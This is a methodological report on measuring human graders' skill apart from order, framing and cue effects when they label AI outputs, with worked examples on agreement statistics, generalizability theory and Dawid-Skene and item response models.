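# Separating annotator skill from presentation effects in human labels of AI outputs

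## What a grader's accuracy score mixes together

In human grading of AI outputs, people judge things like whether an answer is correct, how good a summary is, or which of two replies is better. This report uses "grader" for the people the literature calls annotators, labellers, raters or judges, and "item" for what they judge, whether one answer or a pair. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers from computational-linguistics conferences that used people to evaluate long generated texts. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise choices in 22%, Likert scales (ordered steps such as "poor" to "excellent") in 22% and numeric scales in 21%.

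Projects often score the graders as well, usually by accuracy, which is the share of items on which a grader's label matches the reference label. The reference label is the one the project treats as correct, and it usually comes from experts or a consensus of other graders.

Researchers use accuracy scores to choose graders. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the labelling company Scale mixed benchmark items into the freelancers' work and kept a running estimate of each person's performance on them, and the project discarded data from low-quality workers. The graders in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) had to do well on a screening test, and those in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), who judged AI feedback on fiction, had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had annotated. Researchers sometimes also use scores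 to weight graders' labels. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) filtered out unreliable crowdworkers and then weighted the rest by an estimate of their competence. Researchers use the remaining labels to rank AI models and to check whether a large language model (LLM) can replace human judges. Mei and colleagues found the second use in 4% of the relevant papers at one large conference, EMNLP, in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025.

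Accuracy scores may not identify the better graders. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not improve the model trained to predict human preferences. A low score can come from poor judgement or from presentation effects, which change the label while the item stays the same. An order effect comes from the position of an answer on the screen or in the sequence. A framing effect comes from the wording of the task or a statement about where the output came from. A cue, which is a suggested label, score or earlier verdict that the grader sees before deciding, can also change the label.

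### Skill, presentation effect and susceptibility

For a fixed set of items, let Y(i, j, c) be the label that grader j would give item i under presentation c. A grader normally judges an item once, in one order and with one wording, so all but one of these labels are hypothetical for each grader and item. People also don't always answer the same way twice, so let p(i, j, c) be the probability that Y(i, j, c) matches the reference label, and let S(j, c) be the average of that probability over the items.

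Grader j's skill is S(j, c0), where c0 is a reference presentation named by the researcher. This presentation can be a single screen or a mixture, such as every pair shown in both orders with equal weight.

Moving from c0 to another presentation c changes grader j's accuracy by E(j, c) = S(j, c) − S(j, c0). This change measures the grader's susceptibility, or how strongly they respond to the presentation. The mean of E(j, c) over all graders is the average presentation effect, M(c). When graders differ in susceptibility, the difference is called a grader-by-presentation interaction, and grader j's part of it is E(j, c) − M(c).

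Now let w(j, c) be the share of grader j's items that arrived under presentation c. If the items are equally hard on average under every presentation, then

expected score of j = S(j, c0) + Σ w(j, c) × M(c) + Σ w(j, c) × [E(j, c) − M(c)],

with both sums running over the presentations. Only the first term is skill. The shares w(j, c) are not a property of the grader at all, since the interface or the person who made up the batches sets them.

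Accuracy also stays the same if a new labeling screen causes as many mistakes as it prevents, even though the labels change. To detect this presentation effect, researchers have to look at the labels themselves, for example at the share of items labeled "yes".

### Two graders with the same skill

Most statistical models of grading add their terms on the logit scale. If p is the probability of a correct choice, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 corresponds to a p of 50%, and a logit of 1.0 to a p of 73.1%.

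Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two graders, A and B, choose the better of two answers with log-odds of 1.0, plus 0.5 when the better answer appears first and minus 0.5 when it appears second. Each is then right 81.8% of the time with the better answer first and 62.2% of the time with the better answer second. A happens to see the better answer first in 80% of trials, and B in 20%:

- A scores 0.8 × 81.8 + 0.2 × 62.2 = 77.9%.
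- B scores 0.2 × 81.8 + 0.8 × 62.2 = 66.1%.
- With balanced order, both score 72.0%.

None of the gap of nearly 12 points comes from a difference in skill, yet a project with a pass mark of 70% would keep A and dismiss B. An ordinary interface choice, such as always putting the newer model's answer on the left, could produce this gap if the newer model is usually better on the subjects in A's batch and usually worse on those in B's.

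A third grader, C, has the same log-odds of 1.0 but a stronger pull towards the first answer, plus or minus 1.5. C is right 92.4% of the time when the better answer comes first and 37.8% of the time when it comes second. On a screening test that always puts the better answer first, C scores more than ten points above A. With balanced order, C falls to 65.1%, seven points below A. Both rankings are correct for the order used, so a claim about skill is incomplete without a stated reference presentation.

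The same shift in logits also changes accuracy by different amounts depending on the starting log-odds. On a nearly tied pair, with log-odds of 0, a shift of plus or minus 0.5 makes accuracy differ by 24 points between the two orders (62.2% against 37.8%). On an easy pair, with log-odds of 3.0, the difference is less than five points (97.1% against 92.4%). Tests made of clear cases will therefore tend to hide presentation effects. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used benchmark items on which several trusted labellers already agreed, and these were probably easier than the rest.

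*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports similar evidence. Its experiment used check questions on which earlier graders had agreed strongly. Letting graders see an LLM's suggestions did not significantly change the failure rate on these questions (11.6% overall), but it greatly changed the labels on the ordinary items.

### Random assignment and counterbalancing

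Under random assignment, chance decides which presentation each judgement gets, regardless of the item or the grader. Every grader then has the same expected shares w(j, c), and the items under each presentation are alike on average. The accuracy scores of A and B both settle at 72.0%. Comparing one grader's accuracy under two presentations also gives a fair estimate of how that grader responds to the change in presentation, because nothing else differs systematically between the two sets of trials.

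In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers, rather than individual judgements, to five screen designs for the same 3,000 tweets. They collected three labels per tweet under each design. Tweets are not AI outputs, but the same logic applies. Graders marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when hate speech and offensive language appeared on one screen, and 33.5% when they labelled their whole batch for hate speech before labelling it for offensive language. The groups showed no meaningful demographic imbalance, so the screen design very likely caused the difference. Because each person used only one design, the study can estimate the average effect of presentation but not how susceptible any one person is to it. Ranking all 917 people on one list would again confuse skill with screen design.

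Randomising each judgement avoids this, and recent preference studies often do it for answer order. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot replies, randomised the order of the two candidates and also collected judgements of the same pairs with and without a displayed label. When the team repeatedly split the data from each condition into random halves, the reliability of the combined preferences was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. These figures suggest little noise, but they don't show whether the label changed the preferences, because a presentation effect that acts on everyone appears in both halves. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) makes this argument about LLM annotators and recommends changing the task design while keeping the items fixed. It adds that comparing two designs can reveal sensitivity but cannot measure its full range.

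Chance evens out the shares only in the long run. Over 20 comparisons, about one grader in four will see the better answer first either at least 13 times or at most 7 times, and at 13 the expected score in the example rises by 2.9 points. Counterbalancing fixes the shares by showing each item equally often in each presentation. A fair comparison between graders also requires each grader to see the better answer first half the time, which is hard to arrange because the designer may not know which answer is better. Showing every grader every pair in both orders solves this problem, but it doubles the labour, and graders may remember the pairs.

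Balancing the order of replies across items does not remove the order effect from any single judgement. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), which studies a trained evaluator rather than people, separates the effects of content and order by scoring every pair in both orders. Let s(a, b) be the score in favour of the first reply when a comes first and b second. The content part is ½[s(a, b) − s(b, a)], and the order part is ½[s(a, b) + s(b, a)]. In that evaluator, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part.

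The same arithmetic works on graders A and B. Their log-odds of picking the first answer are 1.5 when it is better and −0.5 when it is worse, so the content part is 1.0 and the order part is 0.5. But people give a choice rather than a score, so estimating these quantities for a human grader takes many judgements in both orders.

### Severity, item difficulty and chance

Severity is a tendency to give low ratings, or to withhold a label, whatever the item. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that two models of identical quality can receive different ratings because one of them drew a harsher rater. A severe grader may still rank the outputs correctly, so severity is not a lack of skill, but it does affect accuracy. Suppose a strict grader accepts 70% of good answers and rejects 90% of bad ones. This grader's accuracy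 is 72% if nine answers in ten are good, and 88% if nine in ten are bad. Signal detection theory provides separate estimates of how well a grader tells good answers from bad ones (d') and how much the grader leans towards one verdict (c).

A grader's accuracy score depends partly on item difficulty, because graders seldom see the same items. Each of Kern's crowdworkers labelled at most 50 of the 3,000 tweets, and a quiz on three randomly chosen stories will be harder for some candidates than for others. Assigning items at random evens out these differences when each grader labels many items, but three are too few.

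Chance is the part of an accuracy score that shrinks with more data. A grader whose true accuracy is 72% has a standard error of about 3.4 points on 170 items, the median sample size that Mei and colleagues found among papers that reported one. On 10,000 items the standard error would be below half a point, but the gap between A and B would remain. In small samples, chance can outweigh everything else in the score. *Auto-Features* (2026), a corpus of car adverts, scored 44 annotator identities against an LLM's labels and removed two, one based on 6 records and the other on 24. Manual review of the affected records confirmed that both had misread the task, and with so few records that review is better evidence than the score.

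### Reference labels have a presentation too

Everything so far has taken the reference label as given. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call expert "gold" labels a proxy for a truth that may be unknown or contested, and observe that if the truth were available for every item, there would be no need for graders. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a labeller's accuracy was how often they agreed with the researcher's choice, so a random labeller would score 50%. Single labels agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on one part of the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a typical labeller agreed with a researcher about as often as another researcher did. A score well above 73% would have been hard to interpret as extra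 skill.

The way answers are presented can also bias the people who make the reference labels, and that bias becomes part of the standard used to score graders. If these people and a grader both tend to favor the first answer and see the pairs in the same order, the agreement this produces counts as accuracy.

Schroeder and colleagues measured how much reference labels change when annotators see a model's suggestions. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 200 quotes from community conversations, and a label counted if three of the five chose it. GPT-4's average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels) was .47 against labels from unaided people and .79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. The study evaluated a model, but the choice of reference labels would affect a human grader's score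 too. Against the assisted labels, a grader who tends to think like GPT-4 would look more accurate and an independent-minded one less accurate.

Screen layout may matter as well, though the evidence is less clear. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet in each of their five designs. The hate-speech majorities from any two designs agreed only moderately, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.48 and 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). Part of that disagreement is sampling noise, since each majority came from three people and different people worked in each design. Even so, a grader's accuracy could differ considerably depending on which design supplied the reference labels.

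### Items with no single correct answer

Some questions put to graders have no right answer, so their responses can't be scored for accuracy. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) showed graders an AI answer beside a real one from a discussion platform and asked which looked more like the work of a real user and which they would prefer to like or endorse. The first question has a right answer because a real user wrote one of the two texts, but a grader who prefers to endorse the AI's text has not made an error.

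Some items fall in between, with more than one defensible rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model how a grader arrives at a rating. The grader has a stable set of options they would endorse on careful reading. Lapses of attention can distort that set, and a forced-choice question then makes the grader pick one option from it. Two graders who each find both "yes" and "no" reasonable may therefore give different answers even though their judgements are the same.

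The paper proves that, even without lapses, forced choices reveal the underlying sets only if the task is fully specified, for example by a "maybe" option that graders must use whenever both answers are reasonable. Its model also assumes that all graders have the same error rates, so it separates interpretation from error but doesn't give individual graders a skill score.

When no reference label is defensible, only a grader's severity and consistency can be estimated. Estimating severity requires only a comparison with other graders on overlapping items. Estimating consistency requires repeated items, ideally with the presentation changed. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, duplicated a random 10% of its pairs with the options flipped and found that human choices were over 90% consistent on average. This suggests that order had little effect in that study, but it doesn't show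 that the graders were skilled, because a grader who always picked the longer answer would also be consistent.

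## Agreement statistics and repeated labelling

The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability in labels, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) sets out. Reproducibility is agreement between people, stability is one person's agreement with their own earlier labels, and accuracy is agreement with a given standard. Most projects report only reproducibility.

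### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two people who answer yes or no by tossing coins will agree on about half the items, so raw agreement makes graders look more alike than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two graders label the same items:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), with Pe = Σ a(k) × b(k).

Po is the share of items on which the two graders agree. The first grader gives label k to a share a(k) of the items, and the second gives it to a share b(k). Pe, computed from these shares, is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same label frequencies but ignored the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level, Pe.

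Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement, and it works with any number of graders and with missing labels:

alpha = 1 − Do / De.

Do is the average disagreement between two labels of the same item, and De is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole table. For categories, disagreement is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't. For numeric ratings, it is usually the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. If there are N labels in all and n(k) of them are in category k, De for categories is 1 − Σ n(k)(n(k) − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

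Kappa uses each grader's own label frequencies, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes, while alpha pools them. If one grader says yes to 60% of items and the other to 40%, and they agree on 70%, kappa is 0.42 and alpha (on a large sample) is 0.40. Alpha is lower because it counts the whole difference in severity as disagreement.

Both statistics depend heavily on how common each label is. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should apply a preference it remembers, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. They agreed on 99.5%, but kappa was 0.000. One annotator must have given every pair the same verdict while the other departed from it once, so the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. On another question, both annotators used a single answer for all 400 items, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. These kappa values reflect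 the lack of variety in the items and don't mean that the annotators were poor judges.

### How a shared cue raises agreement

Suppose two graders each get 75% of items right on a yes-or-no task. Half the items are "yes" and half are "no", and each grader is equally accurate on both types. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.25.

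Now both graders see the same suggested label, which is right 70% of the time. Each follows it on a random half of the items and judges the other half alone. Accuracy falls to 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 75 = 72.5%. When the suggestion is right, each grader is right 87.5% of the time and they agree on 78.1% of items. When it is wrong, each is right 37.5% of the time and they agree on 53.1%. Overall agreement is 0.7 × 78.1 + 0.3 × 53.1 = 70.6%, and kappa is 0.41.

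| Suggestion | Accuracy of each grader | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| Right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 65.6% | 0.31 |
| Right 70% of the time | 72.5% | 70.6% | 0.41 |
| Right 90% of the time | 82.5% | 75.6% | 0.51 |

Even a suggested label chosen by coin toss raises agreement, although it lowers each grader's accuracy by 12.5 points. Two graders who saw no suggestion would have to be 82% accurate to agree 70.6% of the time, so someone who saw only the kappa of 0.41 might greatly overrate the accuracy of the pair who saw suggestions. This example assumes that graders follow the suggestion half the time. Experiments with suggested labels measure the real rate.

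Using agreement to score individuals can therefore penalise the better grader. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that scores each annotator by a weighted combination of self-agreement and average agreement with the others. In a team of three graders who see the 70% suggestion and one who doesn't, the uncued grader is the most accurate, at 75% against 72.5% for each cued grader, but has the lowest average agreement with the others, at 61% against 67%.

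More labels from the same set-up would not correct this, because agreement data don't show which errors the graders share. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) show in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that if the labels used as a standard are 90% correct, a classifier that matches them 90% of the time could be anywhere from 80% to 100% accurate. It would be 80% accurate if it repeated all the standard's mistakes and added as many of its own. The same applies to a human grader. The paper also warns that datasets above the usual thresholds for kappa and alpha can still give misleading evaluation scores.

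### Asking the same grader twice

Test-retest studies give a grader the same items again after a delay to measure how much the labels vary when only time has passed. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The tasks included spotting offensive language and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The 16 people who finished both rounds repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time. The team had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both rates would probably be higher for ordinary items.

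Graders' individual self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 items per person, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, so they may not have differed much in how consistent they really were.

Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed using the two kinds of agreement together to diagnose a task. If graders disagree with each other but give the same labels when they repeat the task, they probably hold different, stable views. If they also change their own labels, the items may be ambiguous or the graders may be careless. To test this, two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these classes did not significantly predict the agreement figures (p = 0.26). The test was weak because the researchers' agreement on the classes was low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

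People seem no more consistent when they compare chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of answers to their own questions. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% for the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". The project went on to test its models only on the "much better" pairs, although with so few comparisons the gap could be chance.

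Repeats of this kind are rare. Abercrombie and colleagues found them in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics. Very few of the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed had measured test-retest reliability.

Showing a grader the same pair again in the same order cannot reveal a presentation effect. A grader who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent as long as the answers stay in place. To find the effect, a researcher has to repeat some pairs in the same order and some in the opposite order.

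Let p be the probability that a grader picks answer X when it comes first, and q the probability when it comes second. If the repeats are independent, two judgements differ with probability

- 2p(1 − p) when X comes first both times,
- 2q(1 − q) when X comes second both times,
- p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) when the order changes.

Subtracting the average of the first two lines from the third cancels the random noise and leaves (p − q)², the square of the order effect.

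Grader A in the earlier example picked the better answer 81.8% of the time when it came first and 62.2% when it came second. A would change verdict on 38.4% of same-order repeats and 42.2% of swapped ones. Someone who collected only swapped repeats might attribute the whole 42.2% to order, when order adds just 3.8 points. A difference that small would need about 1,300 repeats of each kind to reach two standard errors. Comparing how often A picks a given answer when it comes first and when it comes second would reach the same threshold with about 40 judgements in each order.

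Counting changed verdicts is still useful when order effects point in different directions on different pairs. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats comparisons both in the same order and with the order swapped, although its judge is an AI model. Noise changed the model's verdict in 1.4% of 493 identical repeats, while swapping the order changed 8.8% of verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another. The model leaned towards the second statement by an average of 0.036 on the probability scale in the first study, but its average lean in the other was only 0.003. In that study, the order effects on individual pairs must have largely cancelled out, so an average alone would have missed them.

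Noise can be higher than this. Two LLM judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) changed about 14% of their verdicts when the answers had not changed, and the human graders discussed above changed more. This makes the consistency of over 90% with flipped options in *PARIKSHA* more informative than it looks, because the remaining inconsistency includes both noise and order effects.

When the annotators are people, the delay has to be the same for both kinds of repeat. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators became less consistent as the delay grew, and someone who remembers an earlier answer may give it again.

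### Generalizability theory

Counting changed labels works for one grader and two presentations. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, covers many graders and presentations at once by treating a rating as a sum of random terms:

rating = mean + output + grader + presentation + output × grader + output × presentation + grader × presentation + residual.

The output term is the quality the project wants to measure, and the grader term is severity. A large output-by-grader term means graders rank the outputs differently. An output-by-presentation term arises if, say, a narrow screen lowers the ratings of long answers more than those of short ones. The grader-by-presentation term measures how much graders differ in their susceptibility to presentation. Everything else, including momentary noise, goes into the residual.

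A researcher can estimate the variance of each term by having several graders rate the same outputs under several presentations. Any variation in the graders' averages beyond what the interactions and residual noise would produce is grader variance. The same reasoning gives the variances of the other terms.

Researchers can then use the variances to estimate how dependable an average rating would be under designs that nobody has run yet. Dependability is the output variance divided by the sum of the output and error variances. Averaging shrinks an error term only if the average contains several independent draws of it. Four graders who all use the same screen give four draws of severity but only one of presentation, so averaging their ratings does not reduce the presentation error.

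In the following invented case, the output variance is 0.50 and the grader-by-presentation variance is zero.

| Source of error | Variance, one grader | Four graders, one presentation | Four graders, each in a different presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Presentation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Output by grader | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| Output by presentation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
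| Residual | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| Total error | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Dependability | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Reaching 0.80 would take 16 graders with a single presentation, but much less labelling if the presentation varied. With a single presentation, no number of graders could get past 0.83.

A project that uses only one presentation will not notice the problem, because output-by-presentation variance looks like real differences between outputs and the presentation's overall effect becomes part of the mean. In the example, the project would estimate an output variance of 0.55 and a dependability of 0.85 for its four graders, when the true dependability is 0.71.

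Published reliability figures for human ratings of AI outputs usually treat graders as the only source of error. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.53 to 0.57 for one rater's scores and 0.69 to 0.73 for the average of two raters. The experts in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), who rated simulated AI counselling, were much less reliable individually, at 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales. The paper gives 0.79 to 0.84 for averages on those scales, but cautions that these figures are descriptive because the panel differed between transcripts. Each transcript had 8 to 10 raters, and averaging nine raters with the same individual reliability would give only about 0.69 to 0.76. Neither paper's coefficients include a term for presentation.

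Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, come closer to a full division of the variance. They analysed 500 items on whether one sentence follows from another, labelled by four annotators who returned two months later to judge the pooled labels and explanations. They counted any departure from the consensus label as an error. The variance in the log-odds of an error was 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between rounds. For an item of average difficulty, the model's predicted error rate is 18%. It rises to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation worse than average and falls to 14% for one a standard deviation better. These differences are very uncertain because there were only four annotators. The second round also changed the task, so the variance between rounds may reflect both the passage of time and a presentation effect.

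The result depends even more on what counts as an error, so the same data can make either the items or the annotators look responsible for the errors. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the item variance fell to almost zero and the annotator variance rose to 1.41.

High dependability does not make a rating correct, either. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLMs score 2,377 student essays repeatedly. One or two scores per essay were enough for a dependability of 0.80 within a single judge. But the judges' average severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and on most of the essay sets, averaging repeated scores did not make them as accurate as a second trained human. All the judges' scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with human scores, so the differences in severity were not visible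 in the correlations.

### How many graders an evaluation needs

Evaluations commonly collect three to five labels per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how many labels it takes to tell two AI models apart reliably. They simulated comparisons in which the better model is known. They drew a reference set of human labels from a real dataset, then created a model A with labels from a fresh draw of graders and a model B with a random fraction of its labels altered. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and calculated how often chance would produce as large a gap between A and B.

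Drawing labels separately for each item treats them as independent, even though a severe grader is severe on every item. Pandita and colleagues therefore also drew whole graders and kept each grader's labels together across items. One of their datasets had 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. With 5,000 labels and 30% of B's altered, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they treated labels as independent and 0.045 when they kept each grader's labels together. In a dataset of social media comments labelled in batches of 20, each by the same people, keeping the batches together raised the smallest sufficient number of labels from 500 to 2,500.

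The best number of graders per item depended on the measure and the dataset. When the two models were compared on accuracy against the most common label, 40 graders per item worked best for the conversations and one for the comments. For a measure that uses the whole distribution of labels, the best number for the conversations rose from 40 to 100 once the simulation tracked graders. Earlier work by an overlapping team, which treated items as independent, found that 1,000 labels or fewer could be enough with more than ten graders per item. The newer results suggest this was optimistic for some measures, but they rely on drawing the same few graders repeatedly, which the paper acknowledges is a poor substitute for recruiting more.

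The simulations resample graders and items but keep the original presentation, so a difference between two models can be highly significant in every simulation and still depend on the screen layout.

Resnick and colleagues measure an AI classifier's performance by how many human raters it would take to match it. They first score the classifier against one rater at a time and average the results. They prefer this to scoring it against a majority vote when the labels are subjective or when mistakes on obvious items matter more. They then form panels of one, two or more raters from the same data, combine each panel's labels, and score the panels in the same way. Plotting these scores against panel size gives a "power curve", and the classifier's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the classifier's score. In their illustration this is 1.96, so the classifier performs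 slightly worse than a panel of two raters.

Guerdan and colleagues compared five LLMs as judges of toxicity. They found that the judge selected using common measures of agreement with human labels performed 34% worse than the one selected using their own method.

Rater equivalence still takes human labels as the standard, so a shared cue distorts it too. A classifier that is 75% accurate and makes its errors independently of the graders agrees with each of the two uncued graders from the earlier example 62.5% of the time. The graders agree with each other at the same rate, so the classifier's rater equivalence is 1. If the graders see the 70%-accurate suggestion and the classifier doesn't, its agreement with each grader falls to 61.3%, while the graders' agreement with each other rises to 70.6%. Its rater equivalence is then below 1, even though it is now more accurate than either grader.

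## Models that estimate skill from a table of labels

Agreement statistics describe a group of graders, so they are a poor guide to which grader to trust. Statistical models estimate each grader's accuracy from the full table of who gave which label to which item, without reference labels. This works because a grader who often agrees with people who themselves agree with others is probably accurate.

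### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the best-known of these models for patient records, where the true answer may never become available. In their model every item has a true label that nobody observes, and each label is the true one for some share of the items. Each grader has an error table, or confusion matrix, which contains the probability of each answer for each true label. On a yes-or-no task the table comes down to two numbers, the grader's accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items. (Medical papers call these sensitivity and specificity; this sensitivity is not the d' of signal detection theory.)

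Suppose the error tables are known. Three graders with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 vote yes, no and no on an item, and half of all items are "yes". If the true label is yes, these votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is no, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The chance of yes is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though two of the three graders voted no.

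The same result follows from a weighted vote in which a grader of accuracy p has weight ln(p / (1 − p)). *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) proves that no other rule makes fewer errors when the accuracies are known, the two answers are equally common and the graders err independently. The weights are 2.20 for the grader at 0.9 and 0.41 for each grader at 0.6, so it takes six weaker graders to outvote the stronger one.

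In practice nobody knows the error tables either. Dawid and Skene estimate the tables and the true labels together with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Fill in each grader's error table by counting their answers to items of each true label. An item with a 0.8 chance of yes counts as 0.8 of a "yes" item and 0.2 of a "no" item.
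3. Use the new tables to recalculate the chance of each true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three graders have accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 on a very large set of items, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them. Scoring the graders against the majority vote gives 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77. The two weaker graders score too high because each grader's own vote helps decide the majority. One round of recalculation gives 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72, and later rounds slowly approach the true values. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of its solution is hard to guarantee in general.

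These models also have a second solution, in which every estimated true label is reversed and the good graders become bad ones. Both solutions fit the labels equally well, so the researcher has to rule one out, usually by assuming that most graders do better than chance.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the model's two main assumptions, that each grader behaves the same way throughout and that graders' errors are independent of one another once the true label is fixed. In this model, an answer depends on the item only through its true label, so two items whose true label is "yes" are interchangeable even if only one was shown with a suggested answer.

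The error table can still capture one presentation effect, the order of the answers, if everyone sees each pair in the same order and the project records "first" or "second" instead of the name of the preferred AI model. Graders A and B from the earlier example would then both have tables showing 81.8% accuracy on pairs whose first answer is better and 62.2% on the others. Both would average 72.0%, however often the better answer came first in their batches. If the project recorded only the winner's name, the order effect would be mixed into each grader's general error rate. The method assumes that the bias towards the first answer is equally strong on every pair. If it is stronger on near ties, graders who share the bias will make the same errors there, and their errors will no longer be independent.

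### Estimated and measured accuracy

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compared six models on four language datasets that also had expert labels. The Dawid-Skene model's estimates of each grader's accuracy correlated at 0.88 to 0.92 with the grader's accuracy against the expert labels. Scoring graders against a majority vote did about as well on two datasets (0.90 and 0.91) and clearly worse on the other two (0.78 and 0.77). The Dawid-Skene correlations suggest that the model ranks graders well, but they would not reveal an error that inflated every grader's estimate.

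One dataset came from an online game in which players decide, among other things, whether a phrase refers to something new in a text. Seven players had admitted to spamming, yet their median accuracy was 55% and the best reached about 74%. In the error table for one of them, the player answered "new" at least 92% of the time whatever the true label, which can give fairly high accuracy because "new" is usually the most common label in such texts. Because this player's answers barely depended on the true label, they had almost no influence on the labels that the model inferred.

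Half of the players in the game had labelled 13 items or fewer, which is far too few to fill in an error table. A hierarchical version of the model therefore pulls each person's table towards the average for all graders. It predicted held-out labels well on the other three datasets, but on the game its correlation with measured accuracy was only 0.76. Paun and colleagues suggest that the game had a few excellent players and many weak ones, so a single average did not fit either group.

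### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The Dawid-Skene model gives a grader the same chance of error on every item with the same true label, so it cannot correct for the difficulty of a grader's batch. Item response models, which come from educational testing, add terms for the items. In the two-parameter model,

logit p = δ(i) × [α(j) − β(i)],

where p is the probability that grader j labels item i correctly, α is the grader's ability, β is the item's difficulty and δ is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates strong graders from weak ones. In an exam the examiner knows which answers are right. Here the right answers are hidden too, and the model estimates them along with everything else.

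Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), proposed a simpler model called GLAD, in which logit p = α(j) × β(i). β is always positive and is larger for easier items. As an item gets harder, everyone's accuracy moves towards 50%, whereas in the two-parameter model accuracy can fall well below 50% on a hard item. The probabilities below are for two graders with abilities of 2 and 1.

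| Model and item | Ability 2 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter, difficulty 0, discrimination 1 | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| Two-parameter, difficulty 1.5, discrimination 1 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Two-parameter, difficulty 1.5, discrimination 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| The same with a 25% chance of guessing right | 79.8% | 45.2% |
| GLAD, β = 1 | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| GLAD, β = 0.25 | 62.2% | 56.2% |

GLAD cannot represent an item that misleads most competent graders, such as a fluent but wrong answer that looks better than a clumsy correct one. It would tend to infer the wrong label for that item and lower its skill estimates for the graders who were right.

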